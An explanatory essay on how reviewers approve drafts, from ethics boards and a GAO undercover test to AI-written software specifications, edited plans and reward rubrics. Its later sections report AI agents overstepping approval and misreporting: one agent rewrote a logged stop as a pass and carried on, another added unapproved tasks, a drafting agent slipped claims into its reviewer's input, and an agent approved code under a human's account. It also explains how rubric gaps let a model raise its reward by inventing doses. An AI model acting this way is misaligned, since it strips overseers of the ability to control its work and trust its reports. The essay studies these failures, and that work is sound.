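Some board members read a protocol more closely than others. At some boards, staff first check whether the application is complete, according to *Institutional Review Board Assessment* (2020) by Stephen Rosenfeld, who has reviewed studies for such boards. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* describes the next steps at a committee at Mahidol University in Thailand, which has two panels of 16 and 12 members. Every member receives the protocol and a checklist. Two or three primary reviewers study the protocol in detail with a longer checklist, and they may be the only members who know it well. Outside experts help with about four studies a month.

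### Which gaps boards notice

Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, recorded 20 board meetings at ten leading US academic medical centres. They also read the applications, noted which relevant criteria the researcher had not adequately addressed in each, and checked whether the board had raised them. These gaps were already in the applications rather than planted for the study, so the results come closer than most experiments to showing how often approvers notice omissions in real drafts.

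| Criterion | Applications with a gap | Gaps the board never mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing risks and benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Safety monitoring | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Fair selection | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Privacy | 52 | 13 (25%) |

In total, the boards did not mention 152 of these 391 gaps, or 39%. Some of these omissions may have been harmless, because a member may have considered the point privately and been satisfied, or staff may have settled it before the meeting. Even when a board did mention a gap, the researcher did not necessarily close it.

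The main exception was consent, which the boards discussed in 102 of 104 reviews. In 92, they questioned the researcher's consent arrangements or asked for changes. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* notes that the boards in the study also often asked for changes to the research design, which many people consider outside a board's job.

Members may concentrate on consent forms because anyone can judge whether a form is clear. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* (Eder, 2023) cites a survey of 28 non-scientists on boards at the National Institutes of Health, most of whom felt that reviewing consent documents was their main responsibility. It also describes two studies that each observed a single board. In one, members deferred to the experts present. In the other, more members spoke about social and behavioural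 studies than about biomedical ones. Two boards are too few to establish a pattern, but the observations suggest that members comment where they feel competent. Deciding whether a sleeping pill's benefits justify its risks takes pharmacological knowledge, and the researcher who wrote the protocol probably has more of it than anyone on the board.

Ethics board review does not reliably make consent forms readable. *Readability of health research informed consent forms* examined the English versions of 266 forms that Tanzania's national ethics committee had approved in 2020 and 2021. A standard readability formula rated 80.5% of them hard to read and only four easy. Such formulas measure the length of words and sentences, so they can't show whether a form describes the right risks. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* points out that boards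 review the written form but do not oversee the conversation in which staff explain the study.

In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz calls the boards' discussions thoughtful and serious but says they "just sometimes don't cover everything." He suggests that staff could check privacy protections against a well-designed list, which would leave the board more time for safety and risk.

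### One protocol, several boards

When a study runs at several hospitals, several boards may review the same protocol. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports how 35 boards reviewed two such studies. For the first study, 11 of 19 boards asked for no changes, seven wanted changes to the consent form and two to the protocol. For the second, eight of 16 required changes to the consent form and two recommended amending the protocol. Of the 65 changes boards requested to consent forms, 23 concerned readability, grammar or usage.

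The boards at the two coordinating hospitals asked for the most changes, 19 in one study and 15 in the other, and took 57 and 122 days to reach a final response. None of the later boards asked for more than ten. The coordinating boards may have already removed most of the problems, or the later boards may have read less carefully because another board had already approved the study. Four of the later boards accepted an earlier board's decision without doing their own review.

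*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* compared boards that had reviewed the same protocol for a trial in patients with acute respiratory distress. The boards allowed different research practices, and the consent forms they approved differed in how fully they covered the basic elements of informed consent. The forms' reading levels ranged from eighth grade to the first year of college.

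Boards can reasonably disagree when local conditions differ. A study that needs overnight monitoring may be acceptable at a hospital with night staff and unacceptable at one without. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, argues that boards should explain their inconsistencies by differences in the facts, and that inconsistency without such a reason is arbitrary. Eder describes research on less defensible influences, including how a risk is worded and how much the reviewer trusts the people involved. Agreement doesn't prove that reviews are good either, since boards may all overlook the same problem, such as inadequate safety monitoring.

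Since 2020, HHS-supported research conducted at more than one institution has had to use a single ethics board. This spares researchers conflicting demands, but it also removes the other boards that might have caught what the first one missed, so the choice of board matters more. According to GAO, independent boards, which are not part of any organisation that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 25% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. These boards charge fees for reviews, and some policymakers worry that this encourages them to approve studies too easily.

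### A fictitious device and three boards

BioWorld reported that in 2009 Congressman Bart Stupak wanted to know whether ethics boards were "rubber stamping" studies and whether researchers chose boards for speed and low cost. His committee had asked GAO to investigate undercover. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes the investigation.

Investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several official examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators wrote a deliberately vague protocol and sent it to three independent boards, which they chose because the boards required little initial paperwork.

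| Board | What it asked for | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| First | A consent form that a fifth-grader could understand | Approved unanimously, with minutes calling the device "probably very safe" |
| Second | Results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol | Did not approve; an employee later called the protocol "awful" |
| Third | The diagram for recording surgical cuts, and details of times and places | Rejected unanimously; a member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |

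The investigators had told the first board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device for sale. The board took this as evidence that no further risk assessment was necessary, although the FDA's public database listed no such clearance. It approved the study without seeing the animal results. Its only substantial request was for simpler wording in the consent form, which the investigators provided using medical information they found on the internet.

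The second board asked to see the results of the animal tests that the protocol cited. A reviewer can ask for such results without being an expert in the device or knowing whether a claim is false. But none of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

Two of the three boards stopped the study, but a sample of three is weak evidence about boards in general. Even if GAO had chosen the three at random, the share of all boards that would stop the study could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 94%. GAO also didn't submit a sound protocol for comparison, so the test can't show whether the two stricter boards would have obstructed good research too.

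The investigators lied, and ethics review arguably exists to judge honest proposals. This excuses the first board's failure to spot the forged licence more than it excuses the approval. The other boards objected mainly to the lack of safety evidence, and the same text from an honest company would have lacked it too.

The investigators abandoned their applications to the second and third boards because they lacked the time and expertise to fabricate the missing documents. Today's AI models could draft a plausible report of animal tests in minutes, so asking for documents now gives a board less protection against fraud. Direct contact would be harder to fake. The investigators communicated with the boards only by email and fax, and Kutz says a phone call, meeting or site visit would have exposed them.

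GAO also created a fake ethics board, which used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol and asked to add a clinic to a trial that involved invasive surgery. HHS registered the fake board and then accepted an "assurance", a formal promise to follow the rules on human research, from the fake device company. The assurance named the fake board as the company's reviewer. Three HHS employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month, and officials said the department did not check whether the information was true. Yet representatives of one board that rejected the device said the assurance number on the company's website had made the company look credible.

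ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identified the approving board as Coast IRB, a company in Colorado. Coast agreed not to review new studies of FDA-regulated products or admit new participants to existing ones, and it later closed. HHS officials told GAO that closer checks of registrations and assurances would not be worthwhile even if they had more staff. Their office later stated on its website that neither a registration nor an assurance meant it had evaluated a board's competence.

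### Why nobody has measured the protection

The test exposed a bad approval, but it could not measure how many people boards protect from harm. Researchers have studied boards for decades without finding out. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, found 198 studies of ethics review published since 1979. None was a controlled trial of a review procedure. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined these terms precisely enough to measure them. About three quarters examined administrative processes, including one that counted the sheets of paper a committee used. Only seven studied research participants.

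A 2011 systematic review by Abbott and Grady covered 43 studies of ethics boards at US academic institutions. According to Eder's summary, the boards varied in how they applied the federal rules, and there was no evidence on how well they protected participants. Eder found that such data were still missing in 2023.

Boards mostly measure what is easy to count. Nine of the 11 boards that GAO examined for its 2023 report collected performance data, mainly on measures such as the number and speed of reviews and customer satisfaction. Three tracked unexpected problems, breaches by researchers or complaints from participants. Many boards also seek accreditation, but the accreditors examine policies and interview staff and do not audit meetings or decisions.

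Government inspections check whether boards follow the regulations. Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year, while the HHS office that oversees boards averaged about seven. The FDA later found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years, and according to GAO it is exploring AI tools that would let it inspect more boards with the same resources. More inspections would find more violations, but they wouldn't show whether following the regulations keeps participants safe.

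Rosenfeld's *Managing What You Can’t Measure* (2020) observes that no system records how often research injures people, and that even a full record would not show which injuries a board could have prevented. For example, Kutz describes a 47-year-old man who died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug in 2002, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea and other symptoms. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the board had not made sure that participants heard about them. The lead researcher had also repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man who was not licensed to practise medicine in the United States. A better consent form might have led the patient to decline, or he might have joined anyway and died because nobody competent was treating him.

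Harm is also an imperfect measure of whether a board has done its job. Some patients in a well-run cancer drug trial will suffer side effects they knew about and accepted, while researchers running a bad survey may deceive every participant without injuring anyone. Rosenfeld argues that a board's task is to decide whether a study is ethically acceptable, which includes judging whether its risks are worth taking. A board that tried only to reduce injuries could do so by refusing every risky study, including those that would lead to better treatments.

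Researchers also lack a ready comparison group. The law requires review before most medical research can start, so nobody can randomly assign some studies to go ahead without it. Such a trial would also have to be very large. If avoidable serious harm affected one participant in 1,000 without review and one in 2,000 with it, researchers would need about 47,000 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and even more because people in the same study share the same risks. Some privately funded research, for example on new surgical techniques, falls outside the federal rules. But it differs from regulated research in many other ways, and some of its sponsors seek approval anyway, as the company that wrote to GAO's fake board did.

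These obstacles explain the lack of trials that compare review with no review, but not why Nicholls and colleagues found no trials that compare one kind of review with another. A large institution could randomly assign half its protocols to meetings where the chair asks about each of the seven criteria, then compare how many gaps remain in each half's approved versions. Every study would still get a full review, and gaps would be common enough to measure with a few hundred protocols.

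In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS and the FDA bring experts together to find ways to measure the boards' effectiveness. Its suggestions included auditing meetings and submitting mock protocols, which would be a legitimate version of GAO's own undercover test. The agencies consulted an advisory committee and held a public meeting in October 2024. HHS adopted no new measures, but GAO closed the recommendation as implemented because the consultation had taken place.

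### The case for boards that rarely refuse

Defenders of ethics review argue that most of its benefit comes before the board votes. A researcher who knows that a board will read her protocol has a reason to add a count of falls, lower the dose and exclude residents with dementia before she submits it. Rosenfeld writes that plainly unethical proposals are now rare. He adds that a study comparing one board's decisions with no review would greatly underestimate the effect of the whole system, because every researcher has learned to work expecting review.

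In this view, boards exist mainly to improve studies. The regulations require a board to make sure risks are as low as reasonably possible, and it can often do this better by asking for a change than by refusing the protocol. For example, asking for a lower dose of a drug can protect everyone who takes it. If the board refuses the protocol instead, the researcher may take it unchanged to a more lenient board, which would leave participants no safer.

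A low refusal rate is consistent with both arguments, but it would also be consistent with a board that approves protocols without reading them. Suppose researchers plan 100 studies, and 30 would have a serious flaw if nobody were going to review them.

| | Flawed when submitted | Corrected in review | Flawed and refused | Flawed when approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board that researchers take seriously | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
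| Board that signs almost everything | 30 | 0 | 1 | 29 |

If neither board refuses a sound study, both refuse 1% of the studies they review, but one prevents 29 flawed studies from going ahead as written and the other prevents only one.

Few data show which of the two a typical board resembles. Those from Lidz and colleagues suggest limits to how much researchers improve their protocols in anticipation of review. The researchers whose applications they read worked at leading medical centres and had every reason to expect review under criteria that had been public for years. Yet 91 of the 104 protocols did not adequately compare risks with benefits, by Lidz and colleagues' standard, and 59 had a gap in safety monitoring. The protocols might have been worse without a board to satisfy, but the prospect of review was not enough to make them complete.

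Researchers may also learn to write protocols to suit the board's habits instead of the regulations. If a board questions nearly every consent form but says nothing about most gaps in participant selection, an experienced applicant will polish the consent form and spend little time on selection. Her next protocol will pass more easily but may be no safer.

The evidence that revision improves studies is also mixed. In *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, most of the changes that boards requested were to consent forms, and about a third of those concerned readability and grammar. Clearer wording can help a participant decide whether to take part, but it does not reduce the study's risk. Lidz and colleagues observed meetings in which boards requested changes to study design. Those changes could have reduced the risk or made the research less informative, but nobody has reported which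 happened.

AI drafting could make a protocol's completeness less informative. A researcher who writes her own plan for counting falls has at least had to think about falls. An AI model can produce a convincing paragraph on each of the seven criteria, whether or not the research staff intend to follow it. It might also help a conscientious researcher notice a risk she had overlooked. A board that sees only the finished protocol could not easily tell these cases apart, so it would learn more by asking the researcher to explain the plan in person.

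Boards could also rely less on the applicant's account. Rosenfeld argues that the board should assess a study's likely benefits independently, because the researcher naturally believes in it. He has built software for his own reviews that shows other registered trials of the same treatment, earlier discussions of the same study and the board's past decisions on similar ones. A member reviewing the sleeping pill could see whether another trial had already answered the question, or whether the board had demanded a falls count last time. Minutes now often record so little reasoning that members who take up a study later cannot learn why their predecessors approved it.

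To measure how much its revisions achieve, a board could keep the first version of each protocol and ask outside experts to compare it with the approved one, without telling them which is which. The comparison would show whether review had made the studies safer or only improved the wording of their consent forms. It would not capture improvements that researchers made before submitting the protocol.

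## Approving plans and specifications drafted by AI agents

Unlike an ethics board, a developer who approves an AI agent's specification often decides alone, and the draft's headings usually come from the tool that produced it rather than from a regulation. Her one advantage is that an agent can write a new draft in minutes, so she loses little by refusing. In models of agenda control, the drafter has less power when refusing is this easy. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, but being able to refuse easily helps only an approver who notices that something is wrong.

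### From a request to working code

Spec-driven development turns a short request into several documents before any code exists. Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon, and Spec Kit, a free toolkit from the code-hosting company GitHub, follow nearly the same sequence. Suppose the refund manager types, "Build a tool that pays refunds to our customers."

| Stage | Kiro's document | Spec Kit's command | What the manager might see |
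|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | requirements.md | specify | "When a clerk enters an order number, the system shall show the order" |
| Design | design.md | plan | A diagram linking the order database to the card company |
| Task list | tasks.md | tasks | "Write the function that checks the purchase date" |
| Building | None | implement | Code and tests |

Kiro's documentation describes decision points between the phases, where the user can review one document before the agent writes the next. If the user edits the requirements after seeing the design, Kiro can update the design and the task list to match. In Spec Kit, according to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025), the user types a command to start each stage, so starting the next stage amounts to approving the previous one.

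Her second and third approvals probably add little chance of noticing that refunds have no upper limit. The agent derives the design from the requirements and the tasks from the design, so a limit missing from the requirements will probably be missing from all three documents. She is also less able to judge the design and tasks, which are about software rather than refunds. Spec Kit has an optional command that compares the documents with one another. It could find a task that no requirement calls for, but three documents that all lack a limit are consistent. Another optional command has the agent ask the user about unclear points, which might reveal the missing limit. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* includes both commands for production features and leaves them out of a shorter path for smaller ones.

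Kiro also offers a mode for "well-understood" features that produces all three documents with no approval in between. The manager would probably have chosen it, because someone who doesn't know about a gap has no reason to think the feature is poorly understood.

The documents can also be out of proportion to the job. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) asked Kiro to fix a small bug and got four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit gave her many files that repeated one another and the existing code, and she concluded she would rather review code. However, she is an experienced engineer who can read code, and the refund manager can't. She also tried the tools in September 2025, and both have changed since.

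### Who reads the draft

Agarwal and colleagues compared what the makers of these tools recommend with what users do. Between May and September 2026 they interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had released a tool of their own. They also analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, and specification files from 266 active and popular public repositories. The interviewees described reviewing specifications in these ways:

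| Main way of reviewing | Tool users | Tool makers |
|---|---|---|
| Read in full | 3 | 4 |
| Read partly or skimmed | 6 | 1 |
| Left mainly to other AI agents | 4 | 1 |
| Not classified | 0 | 2 |

Ten of the 13 tool users therefore did not routinely read the whole specification. Twenty-one people are too few to show how common this is elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues also think their volunteers were more engaged with the method than practitioners generally, so others may read even less.

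Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where review was a team activity. In one, requirements engineers and the people affected by the system reviewed each specification. In another, several people each reviewed a section, and in a third, a technical lead had to approve the specification. A developer's diligence may matter less than whether colleagues expect her to have read the text.

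Approvers can sometimes skim parts of a specification without being negligent, because the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria express what people want, while much of the rest guides the agent. But the two are often mixed. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 58% of the specifications in their sample devote at least one section to how the software should be built. Length alone is a poor excuse for skimming, since the median Kiro requirements document has 877 words and the median Spec Kit specification has 1,286, about five minutes' reading. The design, task list and code add to that. One interviewee reported not reading the output of agents that produce "a thousand lines of changes in one operation".

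The public repositories contain few signs that anyone other than the author read a specification. Of the specification files with a recorded history, 98.3% had a single author, and in 63% of the repositories only one person had ever changed a specification. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments attached to particular lines. People wrote the other 545, but most were replies, and only 112 opened a new discussion.

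These figures are weaker evidence about whether people read the specifications than they seem. About four fifths of the files have only one recorded commit, or saved change, so they could hardly have had a second author. OpenSpec, the tool that produced 78% of the files in the sample, moves its files when a change is complete, and the researchers' count omits commits made before the move. OpenSpec also doesn't require anyone to approve a specification. Colleagues may also have discussed a draft in a meeting or a chat.

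A second AI agent can review a draft, but its review is not always independent of the agent that wrote it. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) analysed nine pieces of work, including programs and books, from seven projects of their own. Claude Code drafted each document, a second agent reviewed it and the authors then approved it. The reviewing agent reported a fault serious enough to block approval on its first reading of 15 of the 20 documents for which reports survive, but nobody checked whether those faults were real. The reviewer was supposed to receive only the document's location and stage, but in 39 of 81 recorded requests the drafting agent had added text of its own, such as claims that it had fixed earlier faults.

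Drafting a specification also helped some practitioners work out what they wanted, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this could be the method's main benefit. If so, the agent may gain little from having the specification. To test this, they propose comparing agents that receive their developer's specification with agents whose developer writes one but withholds it, and with agents whose developer writes none. Interviewees who found their agents more reliable could not tell whether the specifications or better models were responsible. One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications took about twice as long and used two to three times as much AI output, and that "we couldn't prove it improved the code".

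### Plans that people could edit

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared reviewed plans with unreviewed ones in an experiment where 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks in a simulation. GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now long out of date, had written a step-by-step plan for each task. Three of the six plans were flawed.

About half the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the plan ran; for the others, the plan ran unchanged. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action as the assistant worked. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome, and they earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

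| Task | AI's plan | Trusted the plan, among people who couldn't edit it | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 12% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 94% | 43% | 44% |
| Alarm | Sound | 95% | 92% | 79% |
| Flights | Sound | 86% | 94% | 91% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 15% | 12% |

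Among people who couldn't edit the plans, some distrusted the flawed plans and some distrusted the sound ones, about 13% in each case. These figures combine the groups that did and did not supervise the actions. If these people had refused every plan they distrusted, the share of flawed plans among those they approved would not have changed.

That comparison is a little harsh, because the flawed credit card plan usually worked anyway. The currency plan is a fairer test because it failed every time it was left unedited. It put two trades into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step. The participants' tutorial had covered this rule, yet 84% trusted the plan.

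The chance to edit let 12% of people fix the currency plan, but it also lowered correct results on the alarm plan from 92% to 79%. The other differences were small enough to be chance, and the success rate over all six tasks was 53% without editing and 51% with it. He and colleagues also scored the plans from 1 to 5. Editing left the average score of the flawed plans at about 2.7 and lowered that of the sound ones from 5.0 to about 4.6.

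Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, so indifference does not explain the misplaced trust. People who could edit also found the work more demanding and felt less confident in the plans. He et al. attribute the misplaced trust to the plausibility of the flawed plans, which were neatly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

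The participants were not spending their own money or taking the trips, and people may edit more carefully when they are. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a flaw from that of the task's subject. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, so editors would have fewer flaws to fix and more good plans that they could make worse. The experiment compares having users approve a plan with skipping approval, but not with having them write their own plan.

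### Test scenarios drafted from food-safety law

A reviewer can judge a draft better when she has an independent text to compare it with. In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) gave reviewers 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety rules for this purpose. Two AI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, each turned all 30 provisions into test scenarios in Gherkin, a format that states a situation, an event and the required outcome. In one scenario, the situation is a dried whole egg product, the event is someone analysing it, and the required outcome is that it contains no more than 5% water.

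Ten students trained in software requirements and testing each judged 12 of the 60 specifications, so two people rated each one. They rated the text mostly or fully clear in all 120 assessments, mostly or fully relevant in 95%, and mostly or fully complete in 94%.

The same students also wrote 105 comments, 64 of which pointed out problems. Twenty-five comments were about a missing requirement, clause or variant, such as a type of meat, and another 16 were about content with no basis in the law. Two students could complain about the same fault, so these numbers do not show how many specifications were defective.

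In one case, the law requires inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid assuming it is at 20°C. In the AI's scenario, the system would not record a measurement until the liquid was at 20°C. Both reviewers objected, and one noted that calculating the adjustment would be far easier. In another case, the draft left out the words "Imported by" and "importé par", or "Imported for" and "importé pour", which the law requires on certain imported foods before the name of the Canadian company responsible.

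A specification can get a high rating and still have a serious gap, because the rating describes the whole text. One rated "mostly complete" may be missing a single clause that the company needs to comply with the law. A manager therefore can't tell whether to sign a specification just from hearing that reviewers rated it 94% complete, or that 94% of them liked it.

The comments show that attentive readers with the source beside them do find omissions, but not what share they find. Hassani and colleagues had no expert answer key, so a clause that both reviewers overlooked went uncounted. The reviewers sometimes noticed different things, agreeing on only one of the three specifications that either judged impossible in practice. No one wrote the scenarios by hand for comparison, and a person working through the same provisions might also have skipped clauses.

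Hassani and colleagues consider omissions more dangerous than inventions, which reviewers notice more easily. If a clause is missing, a product can pass every test and still fail an inspection.

### From the approved text to the finished work

Even a good specification protects the approver only while the software matches it. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways a mismatch can arise. In implementation drift, the agent departs from the specification while writing the code. In spec decay, someone later changes the code without updating the specification. If the specification itself contains a misunderstanding, the software can match it and still be wrong.

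| Problem | Specification | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation drift | 30 days after delivery | 60 days after delivery | Expects 30 days, so it fails |
| Spec decay, after the shop extends the period to 60 days | 30 days after delivery | 60 days after delivery | Expects 60 days, so it passes |
| Misunderstanding shared by all three | 30 days after purchase | 30 days after purchase | Counts from purchase, so it passes |

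The test catches implementation drift only if the agent derived it from the specification. A test written to fit the finished code would check for 60 days and pass. Neither kind of test can catch the shared misunderstanding. Somebody who knows the shop has to notice the word "purchase" in the requirements or the test, which is one reason some teams have people define the tests.

Eight of the 21 interviewees described implementation drift and seven described spec decay. Böckeler saw implementation drift when Spec Kit's agent wrote notes on her existing code, then mistook them for a new specification and built the same components again. Benchmarks suggest that such lapses are common. Abdo and Brom cite one called ANCHOR, which gives coding agents constraints such as which parts of the code they may change. The best system obeyed 70.1% of the constraints, and only 19.0% of tasks met every item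 on the checklist.

Writing a limit down still helps. In a pilot experiment by Qu and colleagues, which Abdo and Brom also cite, an agent went beyond its task in 17.1% of runs when its instructions didn't state what was authorised and what was out of scope, and in none when they did. If the refund manager's list had contained a limit, the agent would quite likely have kept to it.

Approving a sound plan also does not guarantee that it will be carried out correctly. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the plan for the trip to Japan was correct and most people trusted it, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When nobody edited the plan or supervised the actions, only 6% of the trips came out right. Having people approve each action raised this to 23%, though most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

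Spec decay is harder to notice because nothing fails at the time. The outdated text may cause errors months later, when another agent reads it. Abdo and Brom report a study by Xu and Wu of what agents do when an instruction file no longer matches the code. Without a corrective instruction, agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. An agent that reads "30 days" in the old specification might thus mistake a refund period that the shop had deliberately extended for an error and change it back. Automatic checks can detect a mismatch between the specification and the code, but a person has to decide which is right. Specifications that name particular functions or library versions probably go out of date soonest, since programmers often change those without changing what the software does.

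Abdo and Brom's records show how hard it is to hold an agent to an approved text. Their workflow listed in advance which files each task could change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compared the files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found an undeclared change. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped in four of those.

A program that synchronises files with the cloud caused six of those changes. The main agent made three outside any task, mostly because Abdo and Brom had asked it to. A verification command caused one, and the agent that carried out the tasks caused one by running an extra syntax check. The count is probably too low, because when Abdo and Brom read all the records they found other undeclared changes that the main agent had marked as clean. The check also compares only the size and date of each file, so it doesn't show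 whether the contents follow the specification. An agent that wrote 60 days instead of 30 in a file it was allowed to change would have passed.

The weak point was that the main agent both ran the check and decided what to do about the result. In one case it recorded a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script altered the wrong line, so the stop stayed in the log, but the agent carried on without asking anyone.

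That stop had begun with a misread reply. The main agent had asked the authors whether to replace some figures in a book, took their ambiguous reply as consent, and added four tasks to a list they had already approved. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The main agent edited them and started them within two minutes, without going back to the authors, who later ordered it to restore the old figures.

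The sample is small, at nine pieces of work from seven projects, and the researchers designed the workflow, were its only users and studied themselves. Claude Code analysed logs it had written itself, and there was no comparison group without the checks. The study therefore doesn't show how often such things happen elsewhere or how many departures the checks prevented. It does document that a rule to stop may not prevent an agent from continuing when the rule is given as an instruction.

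A record of approval may not mean that a person approved anything. Abdo and Brom cite Adam Manji's twelve-week study at a financial technology start-up, where someone other than the change's author had to approve each change to the main code. For 71 of the 263 changes made under that rule, the only approval came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account.

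## Approving the rubrics that set an AI model's rewards

Coding agents sometimes depart from text their users have approved, but training pushes a model much harder to follow its rubric, by rewarding it for every criterion it meets. Omissions are more dangerous as a result, because a model can raise its score while getting worse at anything the rubric leaves out. There is also much more to approve. The refund manager had one list, but a single training run can use 20,000 rubrics, one for each question.

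### From a question to an updated model

Suppose a developer is training a model to give better medical advice, and one training question is from a parent asking how to bring down a four-year-old's fever. Another model drafts a rubric from a reference answer, and a person may check it, though Gunjal and colleagues skipped that step. The model being trained then writes several answers (16 in their experiments), and a judge model decides which of the rubric's criteria each one meets. A formula turns those decisions into rewards, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

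The usual formula is a weighted share:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Some rubrics also cover faults. They either give a fault a negative weight or award points for avoiding it, with a criterion such as "avoids misinformation".

Suppose the fever rubric has three criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2. One answer gives a dose the model invented. The other is accurate and tells the parent to follow the dosing table on the package.

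| Criterion | Weight | Answer with an invented dose | Accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the signs that mean the child needs a doctor | 5 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a suitable medicine | 3 | Met | Met |
| States a specific dose | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 8/10 = 0.8 |

Each of the three criteria is reasonable, and a doctor who read them one by one might well approve them all. But none of them requires the dose to be right. An answer with the correct dose would also score 1.0, so the reward encourages the model to state a dose, whether or not it is the right one.

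A criterion with a weight of only 2 out of 10 can determine which answers training favors if the answers tie on every other criterion. The most common training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers invent a dose and the other 12 are accurate, the invented doses get +1.7 and the accurate answers get −0.6. Because the answers tie on everything else, those numbers would be the same if the criterion's weight were 0.1. An approver who checks the heavily weighted criteria closely and skims the lightly weighted ones could therefore miss the one that drives the training.

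The person who approves a rubric may not control how its criteria are weighted. Gunjal and colleagues converted GPT-4o's labels into numbers themselves, from 1.0 for "Essential" down to 0.3 for "Optional". In another version, they gave the judge the whole rubric and had it return a single score from 1 to 10. That version performed best overall, but it leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge.

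### What people add to a rubric

Writing good rubrics by hand takes a lot of work. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used more than 2,800 hours of human labour to build a test with 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria. One expert drafted each question and its rubric, a second reviewed them and revised them with the first, and a third independently checked the final version. That is about 28 hours per question, although the total probably covers more than writing. At that rate, the 20,000 medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues used would take over half a million hours.

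A cheaper option is to have experts write one general rubric for all questions. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list with criteria such as "response is concise", but it did worse than separate rubrics for each question because it missed what each question required. The developer must therefore choose between a short list that people can read properly and thousands of specific lists that work better. Reading 20,000 rubrics at two minutes each would take one person about four months.

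*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that human criteria are better. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers. AI judges then compared each pair without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human one. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the answer people preferred, so guessing would give 50%.

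| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The seven judges tested were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own, and the average gain was about 26 points. More computing power did not help much. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it used 32 of its own rubrics instead of 4. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from each human rubric, but only 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

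The models often missed requirements that the question left unstated. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. This resembles the refund agent's failure, since neither drafter treated missing information as something to ask about. The difference between human and model rubrics was even larger on safety questions. Gemini 3 Flash chose the preferred answer in 25% of them with its own rubrics and 91% with human ones, which specified when to refuse.

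The 26 points probably overstate the difference on ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues kept difficult pairs, including ones where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. They also kept examples where AI judges had reasoned badly, which would make any AI judge look worse. They measured how well rubrics help a judge choose between two finished answers, which may not predict how well a model learns from the rubrics.

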